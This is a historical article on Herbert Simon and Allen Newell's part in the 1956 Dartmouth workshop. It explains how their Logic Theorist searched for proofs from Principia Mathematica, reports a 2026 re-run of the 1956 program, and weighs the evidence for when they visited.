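# Herbert Simon at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence

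## How Simon and Newell came to be invited, 1954 to June 1956

The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence was a workshop on thinking machines held in Hanover, New Hampshire, from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. About twenty people took part, most of them for short stays. The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the workshop's proposal, and many histories date the field from that summer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell brought the Logic Theorist, a program that searches for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. Neither man had helped to plan the workshop. They had come to the subject by studying organisations and air defence, and their work was well under way before they were invited by John McCarthy, the Dartmouth mathematician who had initiated the project.

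### From air defence to logic

Simon studied organisations and how people in them make decisions. Edward Feigenbaum, who took Simon's courses as an undergraduate, said in the Computer History Museum's oral history *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) that Simon was a full professor, associate dean and one of the founders of the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Simon had already published *Administrative Behavior* and a theory of choice built on "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

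Newell had a degree in physics from Stanford, where he heard the mathematician George Polya lecture. Polya wrote about heuristic, the art of guided search for a solution. Simon (1997), in his memoir *Allen Newell*, says that he and Newell understood each other quickly partly because they shared this interest. After a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, Newell joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. There he ran experiments on small groups whose members could communicate only by written message, but the experiments went badly. One summer his subjects included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out what the answer had to be and behaved accordingly.

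Newell wanted a setting too rich for anyone to outwit, so he and three colleagues built a full-scale simulation of an air-defence station, with crews at radar screens for eight hours a day. To produce the radar pictures, he and Cliff Shaw, a systems programmer at RAND, got a primitive punched-card calculator to work out the positions of the aircraft and print them as maps. By Simon's account, he, Newell and Shaw learned from this that a computer could handle symbols that were not numbers. Simon had met Newell early in 1952 and consulted for the laboratory. On a car journey in the summer of 1954, the two talked at length about simulating human problem solving on a computer, and then went back to their research on organisations.

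A talk by Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, changed Newell's mind. Speaking to about four people at RAND, Selfridge described a program that learned to recognise letters and other simple patterns, running on a small machine called the Memory Test Computer. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell called the afternoon a conversion experience. He saw at once how a computer could do symbolic and adaptive processing of any kind. He walked down to Shaw's office, repeated the whole lecture, and spent the weekend designing a similar system to model the air-defence crews. Newell dated the talk to mid-November 1954, while Simon's memoir dates it to September. Newell's date is the better one to follow because he attended the talk, though he gave the date 37 years later.

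Over the next few months Newell wrote a design for a chess program that would play somewhat as people do, setting itself subgoals and ending its search when it found a good enough move. He presented it in March 1955 at a computer conference in the western United States. The commentator was Walter Pitts, known for his work on networks of idealised neurons. He observed that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Nobody built the machine as Newell designed it, but the paper made his approach public five months before McCarthy and his colleagues finished their proposal.

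Newell had already arranged to move to Pittsburgh and take a doctorate under Simon, on the understanding that they would study organisations. He moved in 1955, still employed by RAND as its only staff member there, and by then they planned to work on chess. Shaw would collaborate from Santa Monica, where RAND had its own computer, the JOHNNIAC. Moews and Shrager (2026), following Simon's autobiography, report in *Executable Archaeology* that the group settled on geometry in October 1955 but soon gave it up for symbolic logic. A geometry program would have needed to simulate diagrams and the perception of them, whereas formulas in logic are strings of symbols and need neither. They took their theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

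By 15 December 1955 they had a version that worked on paper, with people carrying out the instructions by hand. Simon announced it in January, at the first post-holiday meeting of a seminar on mathematical models in the social sciences. Feigenbaum, one of about six students in the room, remembered him saying, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." When asked what he meant by a machine, Simon handed out manuals for the IBM 701 computer. Feigenbaum, who had never seen a computer, read the manual through the night and by morning had decided to stay and work with Simon.

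Simon quotes the story in his autobiography, but he took it from Feigenbaum, so it depends on one witness, who had told it many times. The claim was bold for the time, because Carnegie did not own a computer until the following summer and the "machine" was a program that had not yet run on a computer.

### McCarthy's proposal

McCarthy's plan for a summer project was older than the Logic Theorist. He first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on one participant's notes. In June he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, met Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research, and discussed what the foundation might fund and who might attend. The names she reports from that meeting include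 Selfridge, Marvin Minsky, John von Neumann, the psychologist Donald Hebb and the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, but not Simon or Newell.

McCarthy spent that summer at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York, as the guest of Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the 701 computer. They brought in Minsky and Shannon, and the four signed *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955 (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They asked for a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that all aspects of learning and other features of intelligence could in principle be described so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

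The conjecture would have suited Simon and Newell well enough, but the authors' individual plans were further from what the two were about to do. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out actions there first. Rochester hoped to get originality out of a computer by adding a controlled amount of randomness, and McCarthy meant to design an artificial language in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to itself. Shannon proposed to begin with simple environments and work upwards, setting aside theorem proving and chess because they were among the most advanced things people do. Within two months Simon and Newell had dropped chess and were turning to theorem proving.

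One passage in the proposal comes close to the problem Simon and Newell were working on. The proposal notes that a machine could solve any well-defined problem by trying all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. It suggests a mathematical theory of how complex a calculation is as the remedy. Simon and Newell dealt with the same difficulty by building rules of thumb into a program to narrow its search.

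The proposal's budget came to $13,500, most of it for salaries, and the foundation granted about half. Morison explained to McCarthy that his colleagues found the new field hard to grasp and would risk only "a modest gamble". McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, remembered getting $7,500 but mistakenly recalled asking for $15,000. He also remembered that the money arrived only in December, when most of the people he wanted had made firm plans for the summer, and he thought in hindsight that he should have aimed for 1957.

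### Whether McCarthy knew of them

In the same recollection McCarthy lists the scientists he knew in 1955 to be interested in intelligent machines, and says he cannot recall whether he had yet heard of Newell and Simon. He wrote without looking at documents, and in the same sentence he wrongly names Selfridge as one of the signatories. The proposal is some evidence that he had not heard of Newell and Simon, or had not taken much notice of them. It credits about ten researchers by name for work on networks of neurons but never mentions Newell, Simon or the chess paper.

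Newell's memories weakly suggest the opposite. He and McCarthy had overlapped as graduate students at Princeton but had nothing to do with each other there. Some years later, they met one summer at IBM, when both were visiting Arthur Samuel, who was writing a checkers program. McCarthy talked about the need for programming languages. Newell told the Charles Babbage Institute that by then he already had one, designed for chess and based on list processing, which stores data as chains of linked items.

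He could not say which summer it was. McCarthy's stay at IBM and the reference to chess both suggest 1955, which would mean the two men discussed their work at about the time McCarthy was drafting the proposal. But Simon said the list-processing languages developed alongside the logic program, after that summer, so the date remains uncertain. It seems safer to say that Newell knew Rochester. RAND had sent Newell to computer manufacturers to look for equipment for the air-defence simulation. He remembered staying at Rochester's house and hearing about the politics behind the 701, and he thought this was well before the workshop. So he had probably met at least one of the four men who wrote the proposal. He had also attended a lecture by Selfridge, whom McCarthy and Shannon had wanted from the start.

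### The invitation

McCarthy visited Simon and Newell at Carnegie, where they discussed the program for proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and both agreed to attend. Grace Solomonoff takes this from a letter McCarthy wrote on 23 February 1956. Simon and Newell had not turned to logic before October 1955, so the visit must have taken place between then and the date of the letter. They had therefore already designed a program when they joined, while the organisers had mainly topics they hoped to pursue.

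The proposal had promised that the organisers would ask each invitee what he wanted to work on, and that members would circulate their ideas in advance. Simon and Newell wrote a statement, which survives among the papers of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher from New York whom Minsky had recommended for the project. The *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of part of those papers, lists it with the plans of Shannon, Minsky and McCarthy, in a copy with Solomonoff's notes in the margins. Moews and Shrager report that by May 1956 Simon and Newell were describing the Logic Theorist as completely specified and, based on trials by hand, expected it to prove theorems from *Principia*.

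Before the workshop, Shannon wrote to Simon and Newell. Newell remembered the letter as an invitation to a symposium on information theory that September. It also mentioned Trenchard More, who was working on proofs by computer too. In Newell's paraphrase, Shannon thought More's work was "infinitely further ahead" of theirs, and letters went back and forth about it. Newell called More a student of Shannon's, while Grace Solomonoff calls him a student of Rochester's. More's address in 1956 was the electrical engineering department at MIT, which fits Newell's version better.

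It is hard to say whether Shannon had good grounds. More wrote a paper dated 12 June 1956, *Computer Decisions in Deductive Logic*, and Simon, in his autobiography, credits More with a program for natural deduction, a style of proof that uses temporary assumptions, whereas *Principia* works from axioms. Moews and Shrager could not establish how far that program had got. In the spring of 1956 the Logic Theorist had not run on a computer either, so Shannon was comparing two designs, and he may well have thought More's was better as logic.

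On 26 May McCarthy sent Morison the names of eleven people who would attend (the archive copy is dated 25 May). He listed six for the whole period: himself, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff, the engineer Julian Bigelow, Donald MacKay from London and John Holland from Michigan. Shannon, Rochester and Selfridge would come for four weeks. Newell and Simon were last on the list, for the first two weeks only. McCarthy gave no reason for their short stay, but it may have been because Newell was still a RAND employee and spent his summers in Santa Monica with Shaw. McCarthy also wrote that the group's common problem, subject to change once people arrived, would be how to program a computer to form concepts and generalisations, which the Logic Theorist did not do.

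The table shows where the people in this story worked that year. It draws on the proposal and on a mailing list that McCarthy compiled after the workshop.

| Person | Place of work in 1956 | Time planned in McCarthy's May letter |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | Carnegie Institute of Technology, Pittsburgh | First two weeks |
| Allen Newell | Carnegie, as an employee of RAND | First two weeks |
| Cliff Shaw | RAND, Santa Monica | Not listed |
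| John McCarthy | Dartmouth College | Whole period |
| Marvin Minsky | Harvard University | Whole period |
| Nathaniel Rochester | IBM, Poughkeepsie | Four weeks |
| Claude Shannon | Bell Laboratories, then MIT | Four weeks |
| Oliver Selfridge | Lincoln Laboratory, MIT | Four weeks |
| Trenchard More | MIT, electrical engineering | Not listed |

Several of these men had MIT addresses, but the MIT group that historians later contrasted with Carnegie did not yet exist. It formed around McCarthy and Minsky, who asked MIT for an artificial intelligence laboratory in the spring of 1958.

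## The Logic Theorist as it stood in the summer of 1956

The Logic Theorist, or LT, worked on propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". *Principia Mathematica* bases this logic on five axioms, in which p, q and r can stand for any statements.

| Number | Axiom |
|---|---|
| \*1.2 | (p or p) implies p |
| \*1.3 | q implies (p or q) |
| \*1.4 | (p or q) implies (q or p) |
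| \*1.5 | (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r)) |
| \*1.6 | (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r)) |

Definition \*1.01 makes "p implies q" shorthand for "not-p or q". Chapter \*2 of *Principia* derives some sixty theorems from this definition and the axioms. LT's task was to derive one of these theorems from the axioms and the theorems before it.

### How LT found a proof

The simplest method was substitution. LT compared the theorem it wanted with an axiom or an earlier theorem, and looked for a way to fill in the variables that would make the two identical. Theorem \*2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", needs nothing more. It holds that a statement which implies its own falsehood is false. The proof runs as follows:

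1. Take axiom \*1.2, written with a fresh letter: (A or A) implies A.
2. Put not-p for A: (not-p or not-p) implies not-p.
3. By definition \*1.01, "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p". Rewriting it gives (p implies not-p) implies not-p.

LT had to start with the theorem and search for the axiom and the substitution. The right-hand sides of \*2.01 and \*1.2 match if A is not-p. The left-hand sides do not match at first, because \*2.01 has "implies" where \*1.2 has "or". The definition of "implies" turns the left-hand side of \*2.01 into "not-p or not-p", which matches "A or A" in the axiom. According to Moews and Shrager, the 1956 version of LT did this rewriting as part of the matching and did not count it as a step in the proof.

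When substitution failed, LT could try detachment, the rule that from "A" and "A implies B" one may infer B. LT used it backwards. To prove B, it searched for a known theorem whose right-hand side could match B, then took the left-hand side as a new problem to solve. In Moews and Shrager's run of the 1956 code, LT proved theorem \*2.55, "not-p implies ((p or q) implies q)", this way. With every "implies" spelled out by the definition, the theorem becomes "not-not-p or (not-(p or q) or q)". That fits the right-hand side of axiom \*1.5, which lets the first two parts of a three-part "or" change places. The left-hand side, "not-(p or q) or (not-not-p or q)", becomes the subproblem. Read back through the definition, it is "(p or q) implies (not-p implies q)", which is already proved in *Principia* as \*2.53, so one substitution completes the proof.

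The remaining method, chaining, relies on the rule that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. For example, LT could prove theorem \*2.08, "p implies p", by starting from an earlier theorem, \*2.07, "p implies (p or p)". It would then have to show that "(p or p) implies p", which is axiom \*1.2. Newell and Simon called this forward chaining. In backward chaining, LT would start from \*1.2 and be left with \*2.07 as the subproblem.

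A subproblem might be solvable only by detachment or chaining, which would produce further subproblems, so the search could branch without end. The 1956 program therefore measured its effort by counting each attempt to solve a subproblem by substitution, and it took up no new subproblems once the count passed 50.

### Heuristic search and its rivals

An exhaustive search would start from the axioms, derive everything that follows in one step, then in two, and continue until it reached the theorem. It would eventually reach any provable theorem. But a variable can stand for an expression of any length, so substitution alone turns each axiom into infinitely many formulas, almost all of them useless for proving the theorem in question. LT avoided most of them by working back from the theorem, whose form determined which substitutions were worth making, but it could fail to find a proof that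 existed. Newell and Simon were referring to this trade-off when they called a method heuristic. They insisted that finding a proof differs from checking one. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, quotes their later remark that "discovering proofs is not a deductive process".

Logicians had other ways to settle such theorems. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the variables, so three variables require eight rows, and a formula that is true in every row is a theorem. The table does not produce a derivation from the axioms, but other mechanical methods produce proofs, and they turned out to be fast. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang reported that an IBM 704 had proved 220 theorems of propositional logic in three minutes.

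So heuristic search was a poor choice if the aim was simply to prove the theorems in chapter \*2, but Newell and Simon wanted a program that solved problems roughly as people do. Popular Science reports that some of their contemporaries saw only precise trial and error in LT, with none of the guesswork of human thinking. The matching in the examples above is indeed mechanical. A better argument for a likeness to human reasoning is that LT worked back from its goal through easier problems, as a student might with an exercise in logic.

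### From index cards to a computer

After Simon's first successful hand simulation, on 15 December 1955, the group staged a larger one on an evening the following January, in Carnegie's business school building. Simon describes it in a passage of his autobiography reprinted in *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He and Newell wrote the rules for each subroutine in English on index cards, and put the contents of the memory, such as the axioms, on other cards. They gave the cards to Simon's wife, the couple's three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine, or supplied one piece of memory, whenever a higher-level routine called for it. Simon says they proved the theorems they were given, but he gives them no more credit than he would give the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a geometry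 proof.

Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), a RAND report, came out on 15 June, three days before the workshop was due to open. It sets out LT formally in the Logic Language, their pseudocode for an imaginary computer. According to the abstract, the report concerns "the specification of the system rather than its realization in a computer". Newell and Simon issued a revised version on 12 July, and an engineering journal printed nearly the same text in September.

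To run LT on RAND's JOHNNIAC, the group had to solve a memory problem they had been able to ignore with the imaginary computer. Programs of the time mostly handled numbers and set aside a fixed block of memory for them. LT's formulas changed length with every substitution, and nobody could know in advance how many subproblems a search would create. The group's solution was list processing, in which each item in memory includes the address of the next. The items of a formula can therefore be anywhere in memory, and a program can insert or remove one by changing the addresses around it. On the JOHNNIAC, a single word of memory held a pair of such addresses. Words that a formula no longer needed could return to a common stock for reuse.

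IPL-II, the second Information Processing Language, provided this. The Logic Language became IPL-I only in retrospect. Its lists could hold only the elements of logical formulas, whereas a list in IPL-II could hold anything, including other lists, which made IPL-II useful well beyond logic. McCarthy later drew on it for his own language, Lisp. Memory remained tight. Newell recalled that the machines had only about 4,000 words, and the group soon had to abandon the next language, IPL-III, because it took up too much space.

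According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the Logic Theorist produced its first proof on a computer, of theorem \*2.01, on 9 August 1956. The workshop was then in its eighth week. Under McCarthy's plan in May, Newell and Simon were to leave after the second week.

This rules out the common claim that Newell and Simon demonstrated a running program at Dartmouth. Popular Science, for example, describes the participants presenting "just one operational program, stored on computer punch cards". Specialists have made the mistake too. In a paper of March 2026, an earlier and separate account of his work on LT, Shrager introduces it as a system that "actually ran" when Newell and Simon arrived, but later in the paper he says that it was not yet running on a machine. His later paper with Moews corrects the introduction and describes the program as "not yet completely running on any machine". That wording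 is consistent with Shaw having had parts of it working on the JOHNNIAC by June. Newell and Simon certainly had a detailed program and proofs that people had obtained by following its rules.

That was still much more than a plan, but LT was not the only program of its kind. Shrager points out that Arthur Samuel's checkers program was a couple of years older and also relied on heuristics. Shrager distinguishes LT by its purpose, since Samuel wanted a good checkers player and Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a model of human thought.

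### What LT could prove

LT's best-known result comes from the JOHNNIAC runs that Newell, Shaw and Simon published in 1957. They gave the program the first 52 theorems of chapter \*2 in order, and it proved 38. For each theorem, LT could use all the earlier ones, whether or not it had proved them, so an early failure did not hinder later attempts.

In 2026 Moews became the first person known to have run the summer 1956 version of the Logic Theorist (LT) on a computer. He wrote an interpreter for the Logic Language in Python and copied in the program from the July report, which had the fewest misprints of the three published listings. The program had about 300 instructions and did not work as printed. Some operations had no definition, and one appeared under two names. The most serious fault was in the substitution routine, which would try to replace a variable with an expression containing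 that variable. Replacing p with "p or q", for instance, leaves another p to replace, so the routine went on forever. Moews prevented this by restricting which variables LT could replace, and he also rewrote parts of the chaining method. A full solution would have required unification, a more careful way of matching two formulas that both contain variables. Computer scientists usually credit unification to a 1965 paper.

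The published program could also report that it had found a proof but could not print the steps. Moews added instructions to print each step and wrote a separate program to put the steps together. With these changes, the 1956 program proved 40 of the 52 theorems.

Moews and Shrager tested the version of LT in Einar Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine: A Model Heuristic Program* (1963) on the same 52 theorems. Stefferud had rewritten LT as a teaching aid in IPL-V, the first publicly released version of the IPL language. He added a method for replacing parts of a formula and simplified whatever was needlessly hard to explain.

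| Version | Language | How it ran | Proofs of the first 52 theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1956 | Logic Language (IPL-I) | By hand in 1956, by computer in 2026 | 40, after repairs |
| Published 1957 | IPL-II | On the JOHNNIAC | 38 |
| Teaching version, 1963 | IPL-V | On a simulated IBM 7094 in 2026 | 33, and 2 doubtful |

The higher score does not make the 1956 program the best of the three, because Moews had repaired it with seventy years of hindsight and it ran under its own limit of 50 attempts. The JOHNNIAC version ran under time and memory limits that Newell, Shaw and Simon seem never to have stated. The 1963 version's chaining code contains an error, so some of its proofs are invalid. It printed a proof of \*2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said LT could not prove. The rule it used is sound for "or" but not in general, so Moews and Shrager list the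 result as doubtful.

Shrager's March paper gives another score for the 1963 version, 16 theorems out of 23. This score is not comparable with the others, because some of the 23 theorems came from later chapters and Shrager allowed only a tenth of the effort allowed in the later runs. Shrager reports that the proof of \*2.01 took 5,579 cycles of the IPL machine, and that all 23 attempts together took about 574,000. A modern laptop completes all 23 attempts in a few seconds, but Shrager thinks the JOHNNIAC would have needed hours.

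The 2026 run also tests Newell and Simon's forecast of May 1956, based on trials by hand, that LT would prove the theorems of chapter \*2. The program failed on 12 of the first 52, including \*2.31, "(p or (q or r)) implies ((p or q) or r)", which only moves the brackets. The other two versions also failed on \*2.31. The looping routine suggests one reason for Newell and Simon's optimism. A person holding an index card would probably notice an absurd substitution and skip it without comment, but a computer would not. This is a guess, since the January cards were in English and no one can say how closely they matched the June listing.

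LT's most admired proof is of \*2.85, the theorem that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. This theorem is not among the 52, which end at \*2.64. The JOHNNIAC version of LT found a shorter, more direct proof than Whitehead and Russell's, but only after the summer of 1956, so Newell and Simon cannot have shown it at Dartmouth.

### Letters to Bertrand Russell

Simon wrote to Russell on 2 October 1956 and enclosed *The Logic Theory Machine*, according to BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of the Russell Archives at McMaster University. *Problem-Solving*, Albert Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography, quotes Simon telling Russell that he and Newell had "sought to specify a program that would discover proofs for the theorems". This was a careful and rather modest description of the report, as the JOHNNIAC had produced its first proof eight weeks earlier.

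Russell replied on 2 November that he was delighted to learn that machinery could now do *Principia*. He wished that he and Whitehead had known of it before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand", in the wording that Man Without Qualities' *Bertrand Russell* (2015) takes from a history of logic. BRACERS records that he could also well believe a machine capable of "everything in deductive logic". That went far beyond what Simon had sent him, a program for the opening theorems of *Principia*. RAND printed the letter in its staff newsletter, *RANDom News*, the following May.

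Simon and Russell discussed the shorter proof of \*2.85 in a second exchange, a year later. On 9 September 1957 Simon sent Russell the two papers on the JOHNNIAC version. He reported that the machine had replaced one of the proofs in *Principia* with a "beautifully simple" one in less than five minutes, and wondered whether schoolboys ought to be told. Russell replied on 21 September that he was delighted by this example of the machine's superiority "to Whitehead and me". He saw why one might keep it from schoolboys, who could hardly be expected to learn sums that machines did better. The Portal Site for Russellian in Japan reproduces extracts from both letters. Lewis thinks Simon missed the sardonic touch in Russell's replies, but Simon had started the joke about the schoolboys, so he may have noticed more than Lewis allows.

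The group also tried to publish the new proof. A note dated 13 January 1958, "Improvement in the proof of a theorem in the elementary propositional calculus", lists L. T., A. Newell, J. C. Shaw and H. A. Simon as authors. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not accept it. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says this was "evidently" because the journal was reluctant to print a paper with a machine among its authors. The note survives as number 8 in the Carnegie group's C.I.P. (complex information processing) series of working papers.

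## The visit to Dartmouth and the September meeting at MIT

Newell and Simon went to Hanover, but the exact dates of their visit are unknown. McCarthy had listed them for the first two weeks, which would have been 18 to 29 June. Simon (1991), in his autobiography *Models of My Life*, recalled that they spent "about a week" there. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), remembered "a few days". Ray Solomonoff, who stayed all summer, listed both men among the twenty people who came.

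### Dating the visit

Trenchard More recorded who attended each day from 16 to 27 July, and his lists, which Grace Solomonoff reproduces, include neither Newell nor Simon. Ray Solomonoff noted who heard his talk on 10 July, and on 7 August he wrote down what seven people thought of taking up chess as a common project. Neither man appears in these notes, although Newell had published a design for a chess program the year before and would surely have had an opinion on the chess project.

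The visit may have taken place on the dates McCarthy planned, and Simon remembered the workshop as a June event, but almost nobody was there in the opening days. McCarthy already had an apartment in Hanover, Ray Solomonoff arrived around 18 June, perhaps with one other participant, and Minsky first appears in Solomonoff's notes on 28 June. Newell told the Charles Babbage Institute that he first met More at Dartmouth. In a 2002 note, More described following Simon, Newell and others upstairs to an apartment for afternoon tea, when the mathematician John Nash sharply ordered him to pick something up off the landing. More told Nash to pick it up himself, and Nash replied that he had been testing him.

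More was there for three weeks in place of Rochester, and his attendance lists cover two of them. If the three weeks were consecutive, the week without a list began on either 9 or 30 July. Ray Solomonoff does not mention More among those at the talk on 10 July, so the later week seems more likely. Newell and Simon may have visited that week, about a week before LT produced its first proof in Santa Monica.

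A much later letter from Simon, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, also fits a visit after June. In it, he recalled the group discussing Ray Solomonoff's paper on inductive inference, "a very imaginative proposal" for a system that would learn from worked examples. Solomonoff wrote the paper in Hanover and first spoke about it on 10 July.

All this evidence is weak. Solomonoff circulated his paper again in September, so Simon may have come across it then. Newell also remembered meeting Herbert Gelernter of IBM at Dartmouth, and Simon named Gelernter as a participant, but Gelernter did not attend. According to *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy's 1987 recollections, Gelernter did not start work at IBM until September 1956.

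### Small discussions and no joint project

The group had the top floor of the mathematics department to itself. On most weekdays people met in the main classroom, where one of them led a discussion, usually about his own project. Between three and about eight people came each day. On Wednesday 25 July, More counted McCarthy, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff and himself. Hertog (2026), writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, reports that some participants brought their families for the summer while others stayed a few hours. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist from MIT, visited briefly to argue that the brain is a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical logic.

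One afternoon the group looked up "heuristic" in a large dictionary in the room. The word was central to Newell and Simon's work, and some of the others were evidently unsure what it meant.

McCarthy had hoped that the participants would work together. On 7 August he asked them about working on chess, possibly with an IBM 704 computer. Selfridge and Rochester were willing but unenthusiastic, Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the problem of intelligence, and Minsky firmly opposed the idea because he wanted people to work on his geometry project. The group never agreed on a common project. In a 2006 interview that Hertog quotes, Ray Solomonoff said McCarthy had expected them to "get something really going" by the end, and burst out laughing.

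McCarthy blamed the shortage of money and, above all, everyone's arriving with a research agenda and keeping to it. This was true of Newell and Simon. Newell said they were "fairly offish", partly because they "had already done something", and were completely absorbed in their own work. Still, Simon says he and Newell generally took turns at public meetings, since either could speak for both, so the fact that both went to Hanover suggests they thought the workshop was worth their time.

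### What Newell and Simon presented

Newell had briefly announced LT before the Dartmouth workshop, in a talk in Washington on 2 May. According to McCarthy's 2006 account, Newell and Simon presented LT at Dartmouth, explained how they represented formulas as lists, and described their programming language, IPL. They also compared LT's output with protocols, or step-by-step records, of students working on logic problems.

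Simon adds that he and Newell gave the group the written description of LT and showed "early debugging outputs". Ray Solomonoff kept a copy of the description, with the program listing, which appears in the *Directory of Box A*. The debugging output is more surprising because, if Simon remembered correctly and the visit came before 9 August, people at Dartmouth saw printouts from a program that had not yet completed a proof on a computer. This was probably the closest Newell and Simon came to a demonstration.

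The comparison with students is harder to accept. McCarthy says the students in the experiment were not supposed to understand the logic, only to manipulate strings of symbols by given rules. But he does not mention the experiment in his 1987 recollections. Moews and Shrager place the experiments with human subjects after LT's published runs on the JOHNNIAC. They say Newell, Shaw and Simon first proposed LT as a model of human problem solving and then ran experiments to refine it, which led to a later program, the General Problem Solver.

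Simon's letters from 1956 also don't mention student experiments. On 3 January he told Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had studied how chess players think, that LT's processes "would look very human to you" and agreed in many respects with de Groot's own data. On 2 October he wrote to Bertrand Russell that the aim was to simulate human problem solving as closely as possible. His evidence was that LT's proofs closely resembled those in *Principia*. Records of students solving similar problems would have been better evidence in both letters, if he had had them. Newell and Simon may have tried something informal by the summer, but it seems more likely that McCarthy was remembering a later presentation.

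McCarthy's memory of the lists is easier to trust because he acted on what he learned. He thought list structures were a great idea but disliked IPL, and at once considered adding list operations to Fortran, IBM's new programming language, which had a manual but was not quite ready to run. Simon also remembered long discussions with McCarthy about list processing. McCarthy later advised Gelernter's group at IBM, which built a list-processing language based on Fortran. Its lack of recursion, in which a function calls itself, was one of the shortcomings that led McCarthy to propose Lisp in 1958.

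### The other programs

Several other participants described programs or plans for them, at very different stages of completion.

| Work | Presented by | State in the summer of 1956 | Date of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Newell and Simon | Complete on paper, computer version in debugging | Unknown |
| Proofs by natural deduction | More | Flow diagram, simulated by hand | 24 July |
| Checkers | Samuel | Running | 6 August |
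| Chess | Bernstein | Under construction | 8 August |
| Plane geometry | Minsky | Plan on paper, simulated by hand | 13 August |

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the most advanced working program. Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Samuel discussed how to score different kinds of moves and how to introduce intermediate goals. His program had played well even when its method of judging positions was seriously wrong.

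Alex Bernstein of IBM wanted to turn a chess player's intuitions into explicit rules. He proposed that the program learn by adjusting the weights it gave to different features of a position until it would have chosen the winning player's moves. McCarthy responded by inventing what became known as alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already examined. He recommended it to Bernstein, who was not convinced.

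More's project was the closest to LT. Simon called them "the two concrete schemes brought to the conference", and since More had simulated his by hand, they differed less than LT's later fame suggests. More's talk on 24 July was rather abstract, covering levels of complexity in the machine, the program and the language, and how a machine might understand signs.

Minsky planned a machine that would prove theorems in plane geometry by drawing diagrams. If the machine could reach its goal by first proving that two angles are equal, it would check them in the diagram before attempting the proof, and could drop the idea if they were unequal. A statement that looked true in the diagram would still need a proof, but the machine would waste far less effort on false ones. Newell and Simon had turned away from geometry the previous autumn because of its diagrams. Minsky used the diagram to guide the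 search, which was a better answer to the problem of too many possibilities than avoiding diagrams.

Rochester took the plan back to IBM and gave it to Gelernter, with McCarthy as a consultant. Gelernter had a working program by 1959. McCarthy could name few other direct scientific results of the workshop.

### How the participants remembered it

McCarthy wrote in 2006 that Newell and Simon were "the stars of the show", even though both had left early. In 1987 he had written that only their team and Samuel had results from programs, while he and Minsky "had theories". But he also warned that he remembered well only the events at Dartmouth related to his own scientific interests. List processing was one of those interests, so his account may make LT more prominent than it was for other participants.

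Newell was much less enthusiastic. He told the Charles Babbage Institute in 1991 that he did not remember the workshop having any big impact on him: "It sort of passed in the night." But he did think it had pulled people together. He remembered himself, McCarthy and Minsky, who were almost the same age, as both very cooperative and very competitive. At the time, he did not yet think of their subject as a field.

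Minsky explained his reaction in an interview with Pamela McCorduck, whose *Machines Who Think* is an early history of AI. Grace Solomonoff quotes him describing his "perhaps surprisingly casual acceptance" of LT. He had sketched a search procedure for the geometry machine and simulated it by hand in an hour or so, so LT did not strike him as a great advance. This is understandable, since LT's own early proofs came from hand simulation. But Minsky had only a sketch, which Gelernter took until 1959 to turn into a program, while Newell and Simon had already written out LT instruction by instruction.

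Another reason for Minsky's coolness was that he credited Ray Solomonoff, not Newell and Simon, with turning him from neural networks to symbolic methods. In a tribute to Solomonoff, Minsky wrote that Solomonoff's ideas on induction "completely replaced" his older approach. Grace Solomonoff thinks Newell and Simon did not know this, and that it probably caused some friction. Her history concentrates on Ray Solomonoff's part in events, but Minsky's tribute supports her account of Ray's influence on him.

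Ray Solomonoff was unimpressed by the summer. He wrote in his notes that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and that it had given him an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is". He conceded that "these guys" might eventually invent a thinking machine by working on more and more interesting special problems. He did not single out LT, though it was an obvious example. More's view was more positive. He named Newell and Simon among about ten people who had influenced him, and put them ninth and tenth in a list of 32 names arranged roughly by attendance, interest and importance to the project.

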